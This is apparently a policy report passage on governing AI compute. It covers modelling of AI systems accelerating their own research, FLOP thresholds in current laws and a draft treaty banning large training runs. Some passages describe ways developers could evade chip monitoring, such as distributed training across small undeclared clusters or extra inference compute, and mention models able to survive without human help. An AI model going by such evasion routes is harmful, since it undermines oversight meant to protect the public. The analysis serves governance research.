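A cap on the size of training runs, which limits T but not E, would immediately free only a few chips for experiments, because final training runs use so few. But all of a company's later growth in compute could go to experiments. If useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest permitted run, the cap could even speed up algorithmic progress, because a company with a growing stock of chips could run more of these experiments every year.

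A cap on total chips limits both T and E, but companies could still move chips between uses. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it stopped serving customers, it could double its research compute once. If that doubled E at the start of a freeze, and λ and β were both 1, algorithmic efficiency would grow 12-fold over five years instead of 6.5-fold.

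Freezing only the world total would leave developers even more room to expand their compute. The five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, out of roughly 16 million worldwide. Together they could expand about 2.6-fold by renting everyone else's chips. A cap meant to slow algorithmic progress would therefore have to apply to each developer, and ideally to the compute each one uses for research.

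The effect of a cap also depends on whether it limits total computation or the number of chips. Barnett gives the examples of a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month and a limit of five H100s. The monthly budget would cover the original transformer experiments 25 times over, and it would permit innovations like ZeRO, which need many chips only briefly. The five-chip limit would rule out ZeRO, even though five H100s running constantly at full speed could perform about 13 times as much computation as the monthly budget allows.

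Some treaty proposals include restrictions on research, which would limit research labour (L) and the spread of ideas. Barnett recommends combining compute caps with such restrictions, because any cap loose enough to permit ordinary computing would also permit many innovations. Restrictions on research would be much harder to enforce than counting chips in data centres, since half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more hardware than eight H100s.

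## When AI systems speed up AI research

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, which creates a feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. If the loop is strong enough, AI progress could keep speeding up without more chips or human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is the hardest case for compute governance because progress could speed up even after a government stopped all sales of new chips.

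### From an old argument to a growth model

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. Growth models leave the outcome open, because each generation of machines may improve on the last by less if ideas get harder to find.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) presented an early formal model of AI speeding up AI research. In the model, AI can take over more and more tasks, including those in AI research, as effective compute grows. Davidson also discussed whether software could keep improving ever faster on a fixed stock of chips, and later work has concentrated on that possibility.

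Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research, and they hold hardware constant. Research effort, R, then depends on how many AI researchers the existing chips can run. If doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles that number, R is proportional to A, and the Jones equation changes as follows:

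g_A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β) becomes g_A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if the return to research, λ/β, is above 1. If it is below 1, growth slows down because the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the AI workforce expands.

In Eth and Davidson's version, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, where r is the return to research. They assume for illustration that the first doubling takes a month. With a return of 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With a return of 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. By their very rough estimate, that is about as fast as frontier AI improves today from all sources. So once AI systems can replace researchers, software could improve rapidly for a year even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

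Most of their estimates of the return come from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill have since published an estimate for language models.

| Field | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | not given |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
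| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

Five of the six central estimates are above 1, which makes an acceleration plausible. But the computer-vision estimate measures research effort by counting researchers who published papers. Those researchers had more chips for experiments every year, so total research effort probably grew faster than their number, and the true return would be lower. The estimate also describes the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI systems that can do research depends on the compute needed to run each one. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this mismatch but expect training and running requirements to fall at similar rates.

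Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), which uses a central return of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The limits to software improvement matter a great deal when the return is above 1. If the first doubling takes a month and the return is 1.4, software improves a thousandfold in under five months and the equation gives infinite progress before the end of the sixth, so something must slow progress before then. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how far software could improve before reaching its limits, and asked various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. One of the two later conceded that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic accelerations more likely.

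### The loop from algorithms to capability and back

Full automation is a convenient assumption, but it hasn't happened. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. In their model, better algorithms raise capability, C, and higher capability raises research effort. Two elasticities describe these links:

- ε_CA is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent.
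- ε_RC is the percentage rise in total research effort when capability rises by 1 percent.

When A rises by 1 percent, research effort rises by ε_RC × ε_CA percent. Putting this into the Jones equation gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

(λ/β) × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

Eth and Davidson's result is a special case in which the two new elasticities multiply to 1, so only the return to research matters. Before full automation, the product of the elasticities could be much smaller. It can also fall as AI improves, if research runs short of something AI can't supply, such as experimental compute, suitable data or human judgement.

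Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, with algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripling each year, and set ε_CA at 6.5. If new algorithms help mainly in large training runs, ε_CA would be lower at fixed compute, and the feedback loop would be weaker.

There is almost no direct evidence for ε_RC, because studies of AI's effect on productivity rarely report how much more capable one model was than another.

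### Is the loop strong enough today?

Since ε_RC is unknown, Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be:

1 × ε_RC × 6.5 > 1, so ε_RC > 0.15

They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so the threshold means that one more ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

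For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, in which its technical staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet.

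The engineers' own estimate of 4x is probably too high. A METR experiment in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, and METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, found gains of only 1.4x to 2x. More importantly, research doesn't speed up in proportion to engineers' productivity, because it also needs compute. If researchers' labour has a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, making labour four times as productive multiplies research effort by only 1.6, which is about 3 percent per ECI point. If the weight is two-thirds, the gain is about 6 percent per point.

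The threshold is just as uncertain, since it depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 10x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent, which is below the original 9 percent.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Threshold per ECI point | If each point adds 9 percent | If each point adds 3 to 6 percent |
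|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 42 percent | Not self-sustaining | Not self-sustaining |
| 3x | 15 percent | Not self-sustaining | Not self-sustaining |
| 10x | 7 percent | Self-sustaining | Not self-sustaining |

The conclusion therefore changes only if algorithms improve very quickly and the engineers' estimate applies to research as a whole. Even then, the original conclusion would still hold if research effort had grown by more than about 3.7x a year. The lowest rate in the table also deserves some weight, since algorithms may improve more slowly when compute is fixed.

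A company's research spending gives a rough check on ε_RC. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, ε_RC equals the share of that spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Existing studies imply a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. A company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI systems to reach the 15 percent threshold if the factor is 0.3, and even the whole budget wouldn't be enough if it is 0.15. No company publishes this share, but it was probably small until recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have been at most 1 percent six months earlier.

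That growth is also the best reason not to rely on the 9 percent figure for long. It is an average over a period in which AI went from doubtful use to a normal part of research. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep rising.

### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

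AI research can accelerate without AI improving as quickly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. AI might become extremely good at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster or proving theorems, while still improving slowly at jobs where success is harder to judge.

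A narrow acceleration would disrupt fewer jobs at first, but it could include dangerous skills, since finding flaws in software is also work that a computer can check. It might also be harder for a regulator to notice from outside, because it would have little effect on economic statistics. A narrow system might also discover a method that lets AI learn quickly in unfamiliar settings, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

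The acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose training has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one of them. If the computing costs of the two parts add up, overall efficiency is:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Let A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so that A is 1. A tenfold improvement in A₂ raises A to 1.8. Even an unlimited improvement in A₂ raises A only to 2, because the first part is no more efficient than before. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the first part too. Some algorithms also have limits on how much they can improve. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

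METR has some evidence of such limits. It had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take everything within reach. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and a more capable model could find improvements that these agents could not.

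### Efficiency and capability

The feedback loop described so far uses a single number for capability, which implies that enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper's model defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of compute.

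Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost for free while research waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. With chips and human staff fixed, acceleration requires two returns to exceed 1:

efficiency return = g_eff / g_R

capability return = (k × s × g_C) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

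Here g_eff is the growth rate of efficiency and g_C is the growth rate of METR's time horizon. The share of that growth due to software is s, and σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. The remaining term, k, converts longer time horizons into automated work. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates 60 percent of the work people still do.

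The other inputs are 0.92 for g_eff, 0.86 for g_R, 1.93 for g_C, 0.46 for s and 0.61 for σ. The efficiency return is then 1.07 and the capability return is about 3.5. The capability return is well above 1, but the estimate rests on little data. Tadepalli fitted k to the lengths of METR's tasks, and only 15 of the tasks used were longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4.

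Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the combinations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an acceleration. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker side in 80 percent of cases. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

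The model omits experimental compute, which probably makes the results too favourable to acceleration. Counting it as part of research effort would raise g_R to about 1.15 and lower the efficiency return to 0.8. On the other hand, if AI came to choose research directions better than the best people do, this would enter the model only as greater efficiency at an existing task, which may understate its effect.

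Tadepalli's result is compatible with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, because the loop could be too weak to sustain itself now but become self-sustaining as AI automates more research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been recently, when AI did only part of the research. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI went on automating the remaining tasks at the recent pace.

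### The loop through revenue and investment

AI companies also earn money from better models and spend it on chips, which help them build still better models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) developed a general method for combining such loops. Several loops together may be strong enough to sustain an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone.

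Cunningham and colleagues apply the method to AI. Revenue can buy compute for training, which raises capability directly, or compute for research, which improves algorithms. It can also pay for data. If no feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself alone, and spending on inputs rises in proportion to revenue, the loops' combined strength must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

They don't calibrate this version, but a rough calculation shows how much the money might matter. Leading AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year, and the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, each point raised revenue by about 8 percent. Suppose also that compute has a weight of two-thirds in research and labour one-third, that the engineers' 4x applies only to labour, and that the return to research is 1.

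| Loop | Strength |
|---|---|
| Better AI makes researchers more productive | 0.19 |
| Revenue buys training compute | 0.51 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | 0.34 |
| Total | 1.04 |

The total is too close to 1, and the inputs are too rough, to show whether AI progress is accelerating by itself. Some revenue growth comes from customers who are still adopting existing models, so the two middle figures are probably too high. On the other hand, companies spend far more than they earn because investors expect future profits, so their budgets can grow faster than revenue.

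About four-fifths of the loops' combined strength in this example depends on buying more compute. A limit on new chips would remove the loops that rely on those purchases and leave only the first, with a strength of 0.19, or 0.56 if the fourfold gain applied to all of research. On these figures, a limit on new chips imposed today would still slow progress.

The feedback loop through the whole economy is much weaker so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

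### Forecasts and the laboratories' own figures

Forecasters disagree about how soon the first loop could become strong enough to matter by itself. In a METR study published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Clark's forecast describes a different event from the study's, since an AI that can build its successor might still do so no faster than people would.

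The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in a 2025 takeoff forecast that AI would do nearly all AI research within a few years. The forecast uses a growth model like Jones's in which research taste, the ability to choose which ideas are worth testing, plays a prominent role. Taste matters especially when chips are scarce, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, list taste among the abilities that AI research agents may be slow to develop. How well a limit on compute works may depend on whether AI acquires taste, since AI with excellent taste could make progress on a fixed stock of chips, while AI without it would mostly produce more ideas than anyone could test.

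Favaro and Clark (2026), in Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, compared human researchers' decisions with Claude's at points in real research projects. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Favaro and Clark also report that the code each engineer adds per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but even if research effort rose eightfold over 16 ECI points, the increase would be only 13 percent per point, below the 15 percent threshold.

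Anthropic's most direct measure comes from Favaro and Wright (2026), in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*. They divided the company's research and development into 378 categories of task, weighted them by staff time and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised that work.

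In Tadepalli's model, with human staff fixed, AI can speed up research by at most a factor of (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where α is the share of work that is automated. With σ at 0.61 and α at 26 percent, even unlimited AI labour would make research only about 2.2 times as productive. A fourfold gain would require AI to do at least 42 percent of the work. This is another reason to doubt the engineers' 4x as a measure of total research output, although the formula ignores tasks that AI helps people with but doesn't automate. The limit would rise quickly if the automated share kept growing, reaching about 35x at 75 percent.

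### Rules for chips that already exist

If the loop can sustain itself at fixed compute, cutting off the supply of new chips would not stop progress. Rules would have to limit what companies do with the chips they already have. Eth and Davidson note that most proposals for AI governance rely on hardware, and they expect rapid software progress to make measures based on computing power outdated for the leading developers. They recommend monitoring companies' research progress and testing the most powerful systems used internally, which may be well ahead of the companies' released systems.

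Limiting the compute available for automated research would slow an acceleration without removing its cause. In the earlier example with a return of 1.4, software improves a thousandfold in just under five months. If a rule allowed only a tenth of the compute for AI researchers, and λ were 1, every step would take ten times as long and the same improvement would take four years. With λ at 0.5, it would take only about 15 months, because more of the original workforce would have been duplicating each other's work. Progress would still get faster under either assumption, so the limit would have to tighten over time to keep the pace steady.

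Such a limit would be hard to enforce from outside a company, because an AI agent improving the next model uses chips in much the same way as one writing code for a customer. Inspectors would need access to the company's records or staff inside the company.

Tadepalli suggests that policy should focus on efficiency. In the model, acceleration requires both returns to exceed 1, so holding the efficiency return at or below 1 prevents it, however capable AI becomes. At the central estimate, this would mean reducing the return by only about 6 percent. The reduction would have to be about 27 percent if efficiency is growing 3.2x a year, which is the only estimate in the paper that directly concerns the cost of running models. A government would also be restricting research that makes AI cheaper for every user, and because efficiency comes from software, it would have to control the research itself.

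Eth and Davidson raise the less drastic aim of using policy to keep AI improving at a steady exponential rate. This would give institutions time to adjust, but regulators would have to notice an acceleration early and respond within months. They would also need much better measurements than anyone outside the AI companies has today.

### What laboratories could disclose

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could measure and, in their view, share publicly. To measure the return to research, they want companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and to estimate how much algorithms have improved at several scales of training. They also want total research spending, broken down into staff, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Spending alone misstates how fast research effort is growing, because chips get cheaper every year while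 salaries don't, so companies would also need to publish a price index.

The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of better AI on research. Companies could report what share of their technical advances AI produced, or run a randomised trial that gives some research teams a newer model and others an older one. A difference of one ECI point would be hard to detect, since the threshold is only 15 percent and research output varies a lot between teams. Comparing models ten points apart would give a clearer result, because at the threshold that difference would correspond to about 4.7 times as much research effort.

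According to Tadepalli, the most valuable number is the rate at which the compute needed to run frontier models at a fixed level of performance falls. Companies could calculate this from their own records by tracking how much compute successive models need to complete the same set of research tasks. More detailed data on automation would also help. Tadepalli could not use Anthropic's study of 378 task categories to estimate capability because the company published only totals and withheld the list of tasks and their individual ratings.

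Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, especially research budgets and unpublished efficiency gains. A government could collect them in confidence and publish only the estimated strength of the loop. The timing of the reports would matter as much as their content, because Claude's share of Anthropic's research changed so much within six months that annual figures could miss most of a similar shift.

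## Training limits that must fall as algorithms improve

Any rule based on FLOP weakens as algorithms improve, whether people or AI systems find the improvements. If algorithmic efficiency, A, triples in a year, a developer can use the maximum compute allowed under a fixed training threshold to build a model that would have needed three times as much a year earlier. To keep a given capability out of reach, a government therefore has to lower the threshold repeatedly. Current laws don't do this, and one is more likely to raise its threshold than lower it.

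### Thresholds in existing laws

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to regulators, safety testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | Decision of the European Commission |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Public safety disclosures and incident reports | Act of the legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Public safety disclosures and incident reports | Act of the legislature |

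None of these laws bans training runs, whatever their size. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Standard Intelligence lists the developer's extra duties as adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity protections. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

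*Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP. In California, a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions, but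 it can't change them itself.

A single threshold can't both single out the most advanced models and contain a given capability for long, because the first purpose requires raising it as training budgets grow and the second requires lowering it as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^25 after about 2.1 years, and a developer could then reach it without crossing any of the three thresholds.

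### A proposed ban above 10^24 FLOP

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for the second purpose. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks) is likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would stop general-purpose AI from advancing, possibly for decades, until researchers could make superintelligence safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tries to include every country.

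| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Ban |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

The ban would begin far below the frontier. Grok 4 used about 500 times the compute limit, and DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the limit. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using those models, so the draft sets a separate, lower limit on training them further. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They chose low ones because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

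For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show the coalition's technical body all of its code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training and order the run to stop.

Counting FLOP requires knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The cluster size is based on the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. A small undeclared cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold but would struggle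 to reach the ban. The limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, is less well protected because the same 16 chips would reach it in about 73 days.

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. So the treaty would be hardest to enforce against small clusters, which become more useful every year as algorithms improve.

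New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory market. The technical body would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and factories it couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. Members could trade chips fairly freely, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, since a country could use the equipment to build up its own factories and then withdraw from the agreement. The two countries could also cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling.

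Inspectors would check how owners use the chips, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Members could impose sanctions on a country that broke the rules or never signed, and could turn to sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. That threat is credible only if governments fear superintelligence about as much as nuclear war. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

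### How long a fixed limit would last

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a training run of T₀ FLOP. If algorithms improve at a constant rate, the time until a run within the limit can reproduce it is:

t = ln(T₀ / limit) / g_A

For a run the size of Grok 4's, T₀ is 5 × 10^26, which is 500 times the proposed limit. The example uses only Grok 4's size and does not assume that Grok 4 is dangerous. The times below were calculated for this report from the formula and are not published estimates. The yearly rates come from the literature and differ mainly because researchers measure different things.

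| Algorithmic progress a year | Years until the capability takes less than 10^24 FLOP | Years until it takes less than 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 15 | 27 |
| 3x | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 10x | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 60x | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Scher and colleagues use 3x in their argument. Aaron Scher's separately published estimate of catch-up progress is about 20x, in which case the limit would last only about two years.

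The lowest rate, which Gundlach and colleagues found for small training runs, matters most for small hidden clusters. Someone hiding a few dozen chips would miss much of the leading companies' gains, so a frontier capability might stay out of reach for 15 years instead of six. The faster catch-up rates are more relevant if the hidden developer starts from published weights or distills a stronger model.

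The limit on cluster size would have to fall too. If algorithms improve 3x a year, one H100 could do the work of the original 16 after about two and a half years, while at 1.5x a year this would take almost seven. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

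All these times assume that algorithms keep improving at a constant rate, which a treaty like this would try to prevent. The earlier formula for frozen experimental compute gives much longer times. If algorithms start out improving 3x a year, a 500-fold gain would take about 39 years if β is 0.5 and about 450 years if β is 1. The formula leaves out growing research staff, automated research and unexpected discoveries, so these figures are not forecasts. But with a range from two years to 450, no one could responsibly write a schedule of reductions in advance, and the limit would have to change with the evidence.

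In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower its compute limit as algorithms improve. Under the draft treaty's more detailed procedure, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore block a reduction, and while they disagreed, the limit would get looser in practice as algorithms improved. A treaty could reverse this default by lowering the limit every year unless both countries agreed to stop. The size of each reduction would still be a guess, though a government could correct it later.

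The technical body would test models from the monitored band to see what a given amount of FLOP can now achieve. Training runs in that band may use only approved methods, so the tests would detect gains from better data and unexpected gains from known methods, but would probably miss an algorithm discovered in secret.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues don't think lowering the limit would be enough, so they would also restrict research. They give three reasons. Ordinary progress would weaken the limit by cutting the compute needed for a given capability by around 3x a year. Progress also comes in jumps, such as the transformer, which by one estimate was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and another could come with little warning. Finally, an approach to AI other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

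Limits on chips wouldn't stop research on better algorithms. Half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue were possible with eight H100s, and the treaty wouldn't require clusters of 16 to be declared.

The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would classify each topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue work on controlled topics under supervision, but members would have to ban work on prohibited topics, along with funding, publishing or teaching it. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

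To enforce the rules, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Monitoring that many people looks manageable, but much harder if governments also have to monitor the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, or the millions with basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers could be hard to find.

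They also concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and they point to precedents. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946. In 1994 an international centre began paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA in 1975. But nuclear secrecy began in a government programme, whereas companies and universities have published AI methods for years and people around the world already know them, which weakens the comparison.

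Governments could also use the tracking of researchers and chips to suppress their critics. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence built by a private company would put far more power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That may be true, but it will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence soon, because others will see the harm from surveillance as certain and the danger from superintelligence as speculative. Still, the research restrictions can't simply be dropped, because without them the training limit might last only a few years.

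### What governments could not undo

The case for acting early depends on which mistakes governments could correct later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) takes the treaty as a model, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and gains from running models longer; the training or release of a dangerous model; the release of a model that can survive without human help |
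| Difficult to reverse | Untracked chips; the spread of chip production; distributed training; the failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Most of the reversible items are political, most of the irreversible ones involve knowledge or software, and chips are in between. Barnett rates untracked chips as difficult to reverse in the table, but suggests in the text that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The table seems closer to the truth. Unlike algorithms, which don't wear out, AI chips typically have a useful life of only a few years, so if governments controlled new production, the untracked stock would gradually lose its value.

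A dangerous model that already exists is the hardest case. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, greatly speed up the development of one that could, or be modified to do either. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Developers also make many copies during training and have no reliable way to prove to a rival that they have deleted them all. The treaty would allow an undeclared cluster up to 1.28 terabytes of memory, which could hold the weights of the largest open models, at about one terabyte. If such a model became public, governments could no longer contain it by monitoring large data centres.

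Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone trains a model like this. In August 2025 they judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on training and not monitor how existing models were used. But a year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development, under human supervision. A treaty signed now might therefore have to control what AI systems work on as well as the size of training runs, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

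Barnett argues that no reliable sign will tell governments when they are about to lose their chance, and concludes that they should act early. This supports cheap preparations better than an immediate ban. If nobody can tell how close the danger is, a government can't show its voters that a costly halt is necessary now, but it can justify keeping the option open. Barnett's own recommendations are of this kind:

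- find out where existing chips are, and build location tracking into new ones
- encourage small buyers to rent chips from large data centres instead of owning them
- keep chip production in a few countries
- develop monitoring that can distinguish training a model from running one
- require companies to report capabilities and incidents
- begin exchanging information with China

Some of these steps also have drawbacks. Keeping production concentrated leaves the world dependent on a few suppliers, and steering small buyers towards rented chips gives more power to the largest cloud companies.

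### Ways around the limit

A developer can increase a model's capability without more training by letting it run longer on each problem, as reasoning models do. The draft treaty defines training as computation that changes a model's parameters, so the extra running time doesn't count towards the limit. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of it may be practical only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That will be true of only some tasks. An undeclared cluster could, for example, supply the computing for AISI's simulated network attack, which cost about $46 for a long attempt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may rely too heavily on training compute. They expected the plan to be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, and less so the longer adoption was delayed.

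Distributed training spreads one large run over many sites. If communication between sites didn't slow training, 100 clusters of 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week, using chips worth around $50 million. Real networks do slow it, but leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to train with less communication. Linking the clusters would itself break the treaty, which treats chips that work together as a single cluster, so the problem is detecting the link.

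Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected cheaters to turn to distributed training because large data centres are easy to watch. They concluded that governments might have to monitor fairly small sites, and should track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings. For declared sites, they favoured limiting how much data flows in and out. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow external one could still answer users' questions in text, but it couldn't take part efficiently in a larger training run.

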